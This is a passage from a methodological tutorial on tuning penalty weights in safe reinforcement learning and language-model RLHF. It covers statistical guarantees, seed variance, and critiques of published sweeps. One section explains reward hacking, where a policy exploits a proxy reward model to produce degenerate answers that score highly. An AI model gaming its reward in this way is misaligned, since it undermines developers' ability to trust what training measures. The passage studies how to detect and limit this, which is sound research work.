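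The warehouse will install one policy, and even a training recipe with a mean cost of 18 occasionally produces a policy above the limit. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes a similar point about two separately calibrated language models. If one of them is deployed at random, the guarantee covers the average risk of the pair. Testing both models on the same problems also does not double the number of independent problems.

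The installed policy therefore needs its own test on fresh episodes. If its cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, then 400 episodes give a standard error of 1.0 and an upper bound 1.65 above the measured mean. The test applies only to the saved network, so the robot will need a new test after it is retrained next month.

#### Picking the best of several policies

The team has trained ten robots at λ = 0.4, so it can install the one with the lowest measured cost, and a saved policy keeps its advantage. Suppose each robot was tested on 100 episodes, with the same episode-to-episode standard deviation of 20. The run averages have a variance of 16, of which 400 / 100 = 4 comes from chance differences between episodes, so about three quarters of any measured lead is real. The lowest of the ten measured costs will be about 11.8, and that robot's true cost will be about 13.4,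 still well below the average of 18. With only ten episodes per robot, the lowest measured cost would be about 6.9 and the true cost about 15.4.

The same reasoning applies to return, which is usually the better criterion once a policy is safe. The team can treat the ten robots as candidates and test each at an error rate of 0.5%. This puts the bound 5.3 above the measured cost, so every robot with a measured cost below 19.7 passes, and the team may install the one with the highest return. It should measure that return again on new episodes before promising it to the warehouse manager.

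For a single policy, the team can also check the evidence after every episode without inflating the error rate. Farzaneh and Simeone describe tests that work like a bet against the policy being unsafe. If the limit is 5% of episodes with a violation, the team starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.05 after each clean episode and by 0.05 after each violation, and accepts the policy if the stake reaches 20. The stake cannot grow on average if the policy is unsafe, so the chance of accepting an unsafe policy is at most 1 in 20. A policy without violations passes after 62 episodes, compared with 59 for a test of fixed length. A single violation cancels the gain from about 61 clean episodes, so a team that expects some violations should make smaller bets, with both multipliers closer to 1.

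### When no weight passes

Learn-then-test can return an empty list, and what to do next depends on why. If some measured means are below the limit but their bounds are above it, the team needs more runs. For example, if the grid had stopped at 0.2, Bonferroni over the three smallest weights would have accepted nothing, although the mean cost at 0.2 was 22. With 25 fresh runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound would be 23.7. To keep the overall error at 5%, the team has to plan for the second attempt and divide the 5% between the two attempts. If the second attempt gets 2.5%, its bound would be 24.1, which is still below the limit.

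If the measured means are above the limit at every weight, more seeds will only confirm it. The team can extend the grid to heavier weights, and if those stop the robot from working, the team needs a different training method or a different way of doing the job. Deploying the weight that comes closest to passing is not a solution, because the robot would still be over the safety limit. The in-context experimenters accepted the closest value for the car task, but their rule concerned return.

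Until a candidate passes, the warehouse could keep its existing robot or slow the new one down. *InvEvolve* (2026) describes a similar approach to ordering stock, in which a language model proposes new rules and the current rule always remains available as a fallback. The system replays past data to compare each proposal with the current rule, and accepts the proposal only if it performs better by a margin large enough to cover the worst expected mismatch between replay and real use.

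### When the warehouse changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that the robot will work in conditions like those of the test. Farzaneh and Simeone list changed conditions among the method's open problems, and even a modest change can invalidate a guarantee. For example, *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) applies learn-then-test to settings that speed up a language model. The guarantee covers each setting only when users' requests are grouped as they were during testing, so an operator who groups them differently has to test again.

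*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports an experiment in which the mix of medical exam questions was shifted between calibration and use. Learn-then-test failed to keep the error rate within 20% in all ten repetitions, which shows that the 5% or 10% in a guarantee gives no protection once conditions differ. The experimenters designed the shifts to be hard and were comparing learn-then-test with their own method, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary changes cause a failure.

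A margin below the limit gives some protection if costs rise after deployment. If a busier warehouse raises every cost by a quarter, the mean at λ = 0.2 goes from 22 to 27.5, which is above the limit, while the mean at λ = 0.4 goes from 18 to 22.5, which is still below it. This is a further reason to prefer 0.4 that tests on the old warehouse would not have revealed.

If the team knows how conditions will change, it can reweight its test episodes. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 test episodes had crowded aisles, but 40% of episodes in the new warehouse will. Each crowded episode then counts as four episodes, and each of the others counts as two thirds of one. The reweighted mean estimates the cost in the new warehouse, but the uneven weights make it only as precise as an unweighted mean over 500 episodes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns of this loss of precision,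 which grows with the size of the weights. Reweighting can't account for situations that never came up in testing, such as a new type of shelf.

Sometimes the robot itself causes the change. Workers who learn that it always stops for them may start walking in front of it. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies this problem for decision thresholds, where each new threshold changes the data that follow.

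Simeone and colleagues recommend monitoring the system after deployment and adjusting its settings as results come in, so that the long-run average stays within the limit even if conditions drift. An operator can adjust a stopping threshold this way, or a weight that acts on a finished policy, like the one in the in-context experiments. A penalty weight used in training has already shaped the network, so the operator can't raise it once the robot is working in the warehouse. Before installation, the team has to decide at what cost, over how many episodes, they will retrain the robot and switch to the fallback.

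## When only a few runs are affordable: penalty weights in language-model training

The warehouse team could train 100 robots before choosing a weight, but a team that trains a language model can often do only one to three runs per weight. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and each run still took about four hours on eight GPUs. Testing seven weights with ten seeds each would take about 12 days on those GPUs.

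### The penalty on divergence from a reference model

In this kind of training the policy is the language model itself, which observes a prompt x and acts by writing an answer y. A reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each answer a score r(x, y). The most common penalty weight, β, sets how strongly training discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began:

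J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

D(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Both averages, written E, are over answers generated by the current policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. An answer with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference model contributes log(0.2/0.01) = log 20 ≈ 3.0. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer and positive otherwise.

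Unlike striking a shelf, diverging from the reference model does no harm in itself. It is penalized because the reward model was trained on the reference model's answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like them. Training can then find bad answers that score well, which is known as reward hacking.

Ono and colleagues measured this by training policies to summarise Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of summaries, a smaller "proxy" reward model learned from those labels, and training maximised the proxy's score. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy's accuracy at picking the better of two summaries fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. One trained policy summarised a post about dating as a string of slash-separated fragments, several of them repeated.

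A formula for the ideal result of training shows why the proxy's score cannot be used to choose β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it as

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model writes a plain one 99% of the time and a padded one 1% of the time. The plain answer is really worth 1 and the padded one 0, but the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The formula gives:

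| β | Share of padded answers | Divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward is highest at the smallest β, where every answer is bad. Likewise, the robot's return could only rise as the penalty became lighter. The table also shows that answers can worsen abruptly, with most of the damage happening between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

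### Plotting reward against divergence

Real policies usually improve before they get worse, because training is meant to move them some distance from the reference model. The most useful plot therefore has divergence from that model on the horizontal axis and two curves for each β, one for the proxy reward and one for a gold reward that training did not use. Each saved checkpoint adds a point to both curves. The point where the curves separate shows how far the policy can move before gains in proxy reward stop reflecting gains in gold reward.

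At β = 0.01, Ono and colleagues' standard method reached its highest gold reward at a divergence of about 100. After that, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model rated the policy's summary higher than a human one. The win rate was 15.7% before reinforcement learning, 55.8% at the best checkpoint and 21.0% at the end.

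Ackermann and colleagues found that two training procedures can earn similar proxy rewards and very different gold rewards. In one procedure, they replaced the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. By the formula above, k rounds of this at weight β lead to the same ideal policy as a single round at β / k. In the experiment, a run at β = 0.3 with these resets reached about the same proxy reward as a run at β = 0.06 without them, but its gold reward was much higher. The way a policy is trained evidently affects its gold reward, so the gold reward still has to be measured even when the formula for the ideal policy is correct.

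The gold reward is also an approximation. When Ono and colleagues had other models judge the same policies, the 21.0% became 28.6% with one judge and 13.3% with another, although the order of the methods stayed the same. A team with a real product has no gold model, so it needs ratings from people, or from a stronger model not used in training, on prompts set aside for this purpose. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate on the evaluation prompts, so their reported win rates are probably somewhat too high.

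### Three sources of noise

A test score for a language model varies for three reasons. Another training run would give a different policy, another set of questions would be easier or harder, and the same policy would write different answers if asked again. With Q questions and k answers to each, the variance of one run's score is

σ_t² + σ_q² / Q + σ_a² / (Q · k)

where σ_t is the standard deviation across training runs, σ_q describes how much the policy's chance of success varies between questions, and σ_a describes the luck of a single answer. Take a policy that answers 30% of questions correctly, with chances of success that vary between questions by 35 percentage points, and suppose that training runs differ by 1 point. The standard deviations, in points, are:

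| Test | From training | From the choice of questions | From sampling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 answer each | 1.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 30 questions, 256 answers each | 1.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 questions, 1 answer each | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Using more answers reduces only the numbers in the last column, and using more questions reduces those in the last two. Neither can replace more training runs, just as more test episodes could not for the robot.

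Many published error bars leave out the variation between training runs. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tested small language models on 1,000 additions and computed intervals by resampling the results. One model scored 48.8% ± 3.0. The textbook margin for 1,000 independent questions is 3.1, so the number of questions alone would produce an interval about this wide. The interval describes how this model would do on other additions, so a model trained again with the same settings could score 40% or 60% without contradicting it.

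This kind of interval can also be too wide for comparing two values of β on the same questions, because pairing the results by question removes much of the variation due to question difficulty, though not the variation between training runs.

Recent measurements of those differences vary a lot. Each standard deviation here comes from three runs with a divergence penalty:

| Experiment | What was repeated | Standard deviation, in points |
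|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues, summaries, end of training | Everything, including the reward model | 5.4 |
| The same runs, best checkpoint | Everything, including the reward model | 2.0 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, following instructions | Everything, including the reward model | 7.1 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, school mathematics, answers checked by rule | Reinforcement learning only | 1.2 |
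| Ackermann and colleagues, school mathematics, answers scored by another model | Reinforcement learning only | 1.7 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough, and the true value could be half or six times the estimate. Still, a team that will collect new preference data and train a new reward model for its next release should expect more variation than a team that repeats only the last stage.

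### What recent sweeps can separate

Ono and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for their standard method, and used 0.01 for the one-billion-parameter model. Their new method reduces the influence of an answer when a small change to the reward model would reverse the update. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. At 0.01, the new method finished with a win rate of 60.0% and a standard deviation of 2.0 over three seeds. These results are enough to separate 0.001 from 0.01 for the new method, but they provide little information about where the best value is.

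The grid has no value between 0.01 and 0.1, and another sweep suggests that this gap matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter model on the same task with the same gold model, but tried only penalties from 0.03 to 0.08. Their tuned penalty reached a win rate of 62.2%, about the same as Ono and colleagues' new method and far above the 21.0% of Ono and colleagues' standard method. The results are not strictly comparable, because Ackermann and colleagues' reward model learned from more than twice as many comparisons and other settings differed, but a value such as 0.05 would still have been worth a run. Ackermann and colleagues give no intervals for their win rates, so their sweep doesn't show which of two neighbouring values, such as 0.05 and 0.06, is better.

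Vassoyan and colleagues ran nine seeds per value and could separate only a very bad value from the rest. They taught a small model to add numbers one digit longer than it had seen before. They kept the penalty weight fixed and varied an exponent that weakens the penalty wherever the original model's certainty about the next character was low. The penalty is multiplied by that certainty, measured from 0 to 1, raised to the exponent. Exponents from 10 to 500 all did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and dropped drastically at 10,000.

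The arithmetic explains both the wide plateau and the drop. Where certainty is 0.87, an exponent of 150 already removes almost all of the penalty. Where it is 0.999, an exponent of 500 leaves 61% of the penalty, but 10,000 leaves less than 0.01%, which is too little to keep the model close to what it already did well.

Other recent tables compare values of β that differ by about a point. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, trained a model on mathematics problems at three weights and tested it on five benchmarks, with 256 sampled answers to each problem. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

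| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 |

Xu and colleagues call a penalty weight of zero optimal. The three weights rank in the same order on all five benchmarks, but the benchmarks are not independent evidence because the same trained models produced all the scores. If each weight was trained once and all three are equally good, this order would still appear one time in six. Xu and colleagues report no spread over seeds. If the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, two single runs can differ by 2.8 points by chance, and detecting a gap of 0.9 on MATH would take about 20 runs per weight. They also observed a noticeable decline after long training without the penalty, which is a reason to keep a small one.

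Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared penalty weights (β) of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. Accuracy on school mathematics was 77.3%, 78.4% and 77.8%, and the win rate on general instructions was 92.3%, 92.8% and 92.1%. They conclude that the middle value offers the best trade-off, but they report no confidence intervals for the comparison and changed the strength of an exploration bonus along with β. It is safer to conclude only that a tenfold change in β made little difference on this task, which is useful to know when only a few runs are possible.

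### A study with 910 runs

By contrast, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small language models, most with about 11 million parameters, 70 times in each of 13 settings. The models play text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to switch tools after two or three failures.

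When the original model rarely switches, the result is nearly all or nothing. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned to for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes, and the mean of three runs that split this way would not be close to any of their results.

One number, calculated before training, predicts the odds. The model attempts each puzzle several times, and these attempts form a group. If D is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, then

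P(the run learns to switch) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 · log₁₀ D))

This gives even odds at about 35 groups, one in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80.

The study tested only two values of β, 0 and 1, and 1 is far above common values such as 0.04. With β = 1, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups as with no penalty. At D = 35, the formula then implies that about 49% of runs succeed without the penalty and 31% with it. A team with one run of each would see the same outcome from both half the time, and about one time in six only the penalised run would succeed. Detecting the difference by counting successes would take more than 100 runs per value.

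Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did it with 70 by fitting one curve to all 910 runs and letting each setting shift it. The curve predicted results for new settings between the tested ones, but failed for lower learning rates and other model sizes. The penalty's effect also depended on how training scaled its rewards. Dividing each group's results by their spread did about as much harm as the penalty, but using both was about as good as using neither.

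### Working with one to three runs per value

**Sharing models between runs.** Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole pipeline three times on a general instruction-following task. The win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with the divergence penalty, and 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2% with their own method, which penalises steep gradients instead. If the runs are treated as independent, their method's average is 2.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 16 points. But each pair of runs used the same starting model and reward model, and a paired comparison gives an interval of −0.1 to 4.4 points. A team can compare two values of β in the same way, by training a policy with each value against every reward model it builds.

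**Sweep on a small model, then check.** A sweep on a small model is cheap, but its best value may not carry over. On the same summarising task, Ono and colleagues chose 0.01 for one model and 0.1 for another of similar size from a different family. Ackermann and colleagues took a weight of 0.05 from their work with learned reward models and used it, without tuning, on school mathematics:

| Model and reward | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy at β = 0.05 |
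|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, checked by rule | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, checked by rule | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, scored by a model | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, scored by a model | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The same weight was clearly harmful in the first row, with an estimated loss of roughly 5 to 11 points from three seeds, but it prevented a collapse in the last row. A rule that checks the final answer is harder to game than a model that scores it, so there is less gaming for the penalty to prevent.

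Part of the problem is that β depends on the scale of the reward, as the robot's λ does. Dividing β by the standard deviation of the scores on the reference model's answers makes the weights comparable. The team should still run the large model at the converted value and at values a few times larger and smaller.

**Fit a smooth curve.** A team with seven runs can put each one at a different weight and fit a curve through them. Suppose that the weights double from 0.005 to 0.32 and the gold win rates are those in the second column below. The third column comes from a parabola fitted against log β, and the last gives the fitted shortfall from β = 0.04 with its 95% interval:

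| β | Measured win rate | Fitted win rate | Shortfall from β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 41 | 41.2 | 18.6 ± 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 50.8 | 9.0 ± 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 55 | 57.0 | 2.8 ± 1.1 |
| 0.04 | 61 | 59.8 | – |
| 0.08 | 58 | 59.2 | 0.6 ± 1.1 |
| 0.16 | 57 | 55.2 | 4.6 ± 2.8 |
| 0.32 | 47 | 47.8 | 12.0 ± 5.5 |

The runs scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a direct comparison of two runs would have a margin of error of almost 5 points. At the centre of the grid, the fitted value is as precise as an average of three runs, because the fit also uses the neighbouring runs.

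This precision depends on the curve being smooth. A parabola fitted across a sudden collapse, like the one at 0.001 in Ono and colleagues' sweep, would be wrong on both sides of it. Collapsed runs should appear on the plot but be excluded from the fit. Where runs either learn a skill or don't, as in the puzzle study, the fitted curve should model the probability of success.

Averaging the last few checkpoints of a run removes some of the noise at the end of training, but the average still counts as one run because the checkpoints share one seed and one reward model. Checkpoints are more useful for tracing the curve of reward against divergence, since a single run at a light penalty passes through a range of divergences. Stopping that run early may have the same effect as a heavier penalty. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, the choice of checkpoint changed the win rate by 35 points, far more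 than the seed did. The team should choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and measure the result on another.

**Adjust the strength after training.** The formula for the ideal policy also suggests how to imitate a heavier penalty without another run. If π is the ideal policy at β, then the ideal policy at a different weight β′ is

π′(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − β/β′) · π(y | x)^(β/β′)

To double β, the team averages the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. In the example with two answers, this lowers the share of padded answers from 99.6% at β = 0.1 to 60%, exactly what training at β = 0.2 would have given. In practice the result is approximate, because real training doesn't reach the ideal policy and because language models write one token at a time, while the formula applies to whole answers. The method also requires running both models, but it lets the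 team try many penalty strengths on one trained policy and test each on fresh prompts, as it would a stopping threshold.

With so few runs, it is more accurate to report a range of weights than a single best value. If the smallest difference that matters in the example is 4 points of win rate, the curve supports any of the tested weights from 0.02 to 0.08, rules out 0.01 and 0.32, and leaves 0.16 undecided. The team can pick 0.04, the middle value, and use its remaining runs to repeat it with new reward models.

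A weight on harmful answers should be tested the same way, but with the win rate replaced by how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Both rates matter because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. A few runs can reveal large effects, such as the jump in violations when the TherapyGym sweep removed its penalty, but ranking two neighbouring weights that both keep violations low would take many more runs.

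## Checking a sweep that someone else has reported

Many teams start from a penalty weight another group has published, so they have to judge the sweep from its tables and plots. The warehouse team's methods also work on other people's results if the experimenters report the number of runs, the spread between them and how they picked the value.

### A sweep of 2,480 runs

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measures how return and cost change with the penalty weight. The first version covered four tasks, and the March 2026 revision covers eight, all from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In four of the eight, a small robot in a flat arena has to circle, drive to goals, press buttons or push a box. In the other four, a legged robot has to run below a speed limit.

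The study covered 25 fixed weights per task, from 0.1 to 10, each 1.21 times the one before, with ten seeds per weight, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another 480 runs, at two cost limits per task, compared three ways of meeting the limit: a fixed weight read from the curve, the standard rule for an adaptive weight, and a controller of the type Stooke and colleagues proposed. The study took about 57,000 core-hours, or 23 per run.

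With ten seeds, neighbouring weights this close together are hard to tell apart. Spoor and colleagues therefore smoothed the results across weights and plotted return against cost with a 95% confidence band. They took the best fixed weight to be the one at which the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit:

| Task | Best weight, limit 25 | Best weight, second limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
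| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 | 10 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 | 10 |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 | 10 |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 | 10 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | 400 |
| Walker | 1.19 | 0.53 | 400 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | 400 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | 400 |

At the same limit of 25, the best weight varies by a factor of six between tasks. In the first version, Spoor and colleagues listed as a limitation that different reward units could have caused this. In the revision, they rescaled the updates to remove the effect of units, and the best weights still differ.

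A weight doesn't carry over between limits either. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raises the best weight by a third on Circle but triples it on Push. Loosening the limit to 400 roughly halves the weight for three of the running robots and divides it by 16 for the hopper. The hopper's weight of 0.07 is below the smallest weight in the grid, so it seems to be an extrapolation and deserves less trust than the other fifteen values.

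The first version suggests one reason the weight is so hard to set. On its four tasks, return rose almost in a straight line with cost. If the trade-off curve were exactly straight, all the policies on it would score equally at one weight, and at any other weight ideal training would produce a policy at one end of the curve.

The best way to adapt the weight also depended on the task. With six seeds per method in the first version, the controller spent less of training above the limit than the standard rule on Circle (17% compared with 45%) and on Push (2% compared with 21%). These percentages are counted from the first time cost reached the limit. On Button the controller spent slightly more of training above the limit, and on Goal it never reached the limit. All of these results come from one choice of controller settings, which didn't suit every task, but other settings might.

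In a smaller test on Circle, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues changed the training algorithm and got a different, less favourable trade-off curve. They call the result preliminary, but it is a good reason to repeat a sweep after changing algorithms.

### Recalculating one row

In the revision's main table, all three methods break the limit of 25 on the Goal task. Each entry has a mean and a standard deviation over ten runs, which is enough to compute a 95% interval. For the fixed weight it is

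25.5 ± 2.262 × 1.8 / √10 = 25.5 ± 1.3

and the three methods compare like this, with rounded means and standard deviations:

| Method | Mean cost | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Is the mean above 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 2.31 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 24.2 to 26.8 | Undecided |
| Standard adaptive rule | 25.5 | 0.6 | 25.1 to 25.9 | Yes, by about 0.5 |
| Controller | 30.9 | 2.0 | 29.4 to 32.3 | Yes, by about 6 |

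The same mark in the table therefore covers three different situations. For the fixed weight, the evidence doesn't show whether the true mean cost is above the limit of 25, and it could hardly have done so. Spoor and colleagues chose the weight to give a mean cost of exactly 25, so even a perfect choice would measure above the limit about half the time. If the true mean is 25.5, it would take about 100 runs to show that it is above 25.

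The standard rule's excess is clear when considered alone, but it is only 2% of the limit. The table has 48 mean costs (eight tasks, two limits and three methods), so even if every method hit its limit exactly, two or three of the intervals would miss it by chance. The standard rule's excess is small enough to be one of those misses, but the controller's is far too large to be explained by chance.

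The controller may have been too slow. Its weight started at 1.0 and had to reach roughly 2.3. Spoor and colleagues used an integral gain of 0.0001, so an excess cost of 6 raises the weight by 0.0006 per update. If updates came every 20,000 steps, as in the first version, the 30 million training steps allowed 1,500 updates, and a constant excess of 6 would have added only 0.9 to the weight. A larger gain might have removed most of the excess.

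The mean returns of the fixed weight and the standard rule differ by 0.97, with a Welch confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4. The comparison is fair because both have the same mean cost, but the interval includes zero, so it is unclear which has the higher mean return. A reader could treat the returns as equivalent only if a difference of 2.4 would not matter.

#### What lies behind the standard deviations

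These intervals assume that the standard deviations measure the spread between seeds, which a reviewer should confirm. In the study's captions, the shaded bands on the training curves are the standard deviation over seeds, but the trade-off plots refer to standard deviations over the last 5% of training. A spread over time would not measure how much training runs differ.

The averaging also matters to anyone who wants to install a policy. The last 5% of training is 1.5 million steps, or about 75 updates of the weight, so each run's cost is an average over many successive policies. In the first version, the weight oscillated noticeably under the standard rule. The cost of a run's final policy could therefore be much further from 25 than the standard deviation of 0.6 suggests, so that policy needs its own test.

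#### How the fixed weight was chosen

Spoor and colleagues chose a weight of 2.31, which falls between the neighbouring grid values of 2.15 and 2.61. They read it from the smoothed curve, at the point where the curve crosses the limit, and then trained ten new runs with it. This avoids most selection bias. Luck also has less influence on the crossing point than it would on the highest of 25 noisy returns.

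The paper doesn't state whether the new runs reused the grid's seed numbers. If they did, and if a seed's effect carries over between nearby weights, some of the chance variation that placed the crossing at 2.31 would reappear in the check. The effect is probably small here, but one sentence in the paper would have ruled it out. The code is public, but individual seeds' curves are available only on request, so a reader can't easily check whether the ten costs form separate clusters.

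The study is strong evidence that a penalty weight needs a new sweep for each task and each limit. It is weaker evidence about which update rule is better, because the controller had only one group of settings. It doesn't support ranking methods whose costs differ by less than a point.

### A light grid search

Wagner and colleagues describe their search much more briefly. Their method, SB-TRPO, has a safety bias instead of a penalty weight. At each update, the method estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change in the policy could achieve, and the bias sets the fraction of that reduction the update must achieve. With a bias of 0.75 and a possible reduction of 4, the update must lower cost by about 3 and can raise return as long as it meets that requirement.

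They settled on 0.75 for every task after what they call a light grid search between 0.6 and 0.9, and describe the method as robust to this choice. But the roughly linear trade-off across that range means that every change in the bias has an effect. Another version of the paper gives results for two neighbouring values:

| Task | Return at 0.70 | Return at 0.75 | Episodes without a violation at 0.70 | Episodes without a violation at 0.75 |
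|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | 0.66 | 0.42 | 70% | 79% |
| Driving to a goal | 3.5 | 2.3 | 66% | 68% |
| Swimming below a speed limit | 29 | 49 | 85% | 98% |

On the first two tasks, the small increase from 0.70 to 0.75 reduced the return by about a third. On the swimming task, the heavier bias improved both measures, contrary to the expected trade-off, so noise or unstable training may have contributed.

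A reader can't tell which from the published spreads. Wagner and colleagues trained five seeds per task and describe their standard deviations as variability across seeds. However, the standard deviation of n nonnegative numbers can't exceed √n times their mean, which is 2.24 times the mean for five seeds. In their main table, SB-TRPO's cost on a hopping task is 0.00028 ± 0.00208, a ratio of 7.4, which is impossible for five seed averages. The reported standard deviations probably pool many points in training from each seed. A reader therefore can't divide them by √5 to get a standard error, or compute an interval for the difference between 0.70 and 0.75.

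The choice of 0.75 also depends on whether training uses a critic. The main results use a variant without one, which judges actions only by how episodes turned out. When Wagner and colleagues added a critic and kept the bias at 0.75, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 66% to 40% on a task with a simulated car. Increasing the bias to 0.8 raised the share to 62%.

Unequal tuning also affects the comparison with other methods. Wagner and colleagues tuned their own new setting on the benchmark tasks, but kept the rival methods' default settings except for the cost limit, which they set to zero. They aimed to avoid violations entirely, yet at 0.75 between 21% and 34% of episodes on the pushing and goal tasks had at least one. They acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

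In the search, higher values of the safety bias generally gave safer policies and less return, so the bias works as a control. That makes 0.75 a reasonable first value for a team using the same variant. The search doesn't show that 0.75 is better than 0.7 or 0.8, and a team with a firm safety requirement would still need its own sweep.

### One seed per value

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, add a warning signal to an adaptive penalty weight. A pretrained image model compares each camera frame from a simulated racing car with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and gives a danger score between 0 and 1. The weight then follows this rule:

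new λ = max(0, old λ + η₁ × (cost − d) + η₂ × (average danger − τ))

Here η₁ is 0.035, the cost limit d is 25 and the danger threshold τ is 0.5. Tetteh and Fleming call performance robust for η₂ between 0.005 and 0.02, with the best value near their default of 0.01. They base this on one seed per value, trained for 50 rounds. If each round has 2,000 steps, as in their list of settings, these runs would be a tenth as long as their main runs. Their caption describes the curves as illustrative pilot sweeps, which is a fairer description than "robust".

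Their other results show how little one seed can reveal. Five full runs of the method with identical settings had costs of 16.1, 22.4, 32.6, 24.1 and 17.4. The highest and lowest differ by 16.5, so a single run at each of several values could easily suggest an effect that isn't there or hide one that is. The mean is 22.5, below the limit, but its 95% interval runs from 14.4 to 30.7. (Tetteh and Fleming give the standard deviation as 5.9, which comes from dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less gives 6.5.)

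The claim of robustness may still be true, but less useful, because the new term is so small. The danger score can exceed the threshold by at most 0.5, so at η₂ = 0.01 the new term can add at most 0.005 to the weight in one update. An excess cost of 0.14 adds as much through the ordinary term. Doubling or halving a term this small should hardly matter. In a comparison with three seeds per setting, switching the term off changed the mean cost only from 40.2 to 40.7. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the interval for the difference extends about 26 points in each direction.

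Tetteh and Fleming also report a sweep over the cost limit, using a version of the method without the danger term. They list one seed for each limit, with these costs:

| Cost limit | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| 15 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 40.7 |
| 35 | 46.5 |

They conclude that tightening the limit only widens the violation. The run at 15 does suggest that the method failed to hold a tight limit, since its cost was 27.5 above the limit and seeds at the middle limit varied with a standard deviation of only about 6. One run can be enough to reveal a failure that large. But the differences between the three costs are no larger than the noise. The middle row's cost of 40.7 is also identical to the three-seed average in the main table, so that row may not be a single run.

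The returns need a separate check. In training, the car's reward includes a bonus from the image model of up to 0.1 per step, or 100 over a 1,000-step episode. The five policies had a mean return of 31.8 in training but 0.07 in one set of tests on new episodes, so most of the training return was probably bonus. A sweep scored on training return would therefore favour settings that earn a high bonus over settings that get the car around the track.

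A reader can use the sweep to choose a range for a pilot study. Tetteh and Fleming recommend trying 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on a new task, which is sensible if the team runs several seeds for each value and also tests a weight of zero.

### A checklist for reviewers

The order matters because an early failure makes the later answers less useful. For example, a narrow confidence interval won't help if the experimenters never measured cost on its own.

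| | Question | Sign that the experimenters missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did they set the safety requirement before the search, and say whether it applies to mean cost, to each policy or to each episode? | The limit first appears next to the results, or "safe" has no definition. |
| 2 | Did they measure return and cost separately, without training bonuses and on new episodes? | The only result is a combined score, or return collapses in testing. |
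| 3 | Does the grid run from clearly too light to clearly too heavy, with the chosen value well inside? | The chosen value is the smallest or largest tested, or lies outside the grid. |
| 4 | How many complete training runs did each value get? | The number of seeds is missing, or a plot has one line per value and no spread. |
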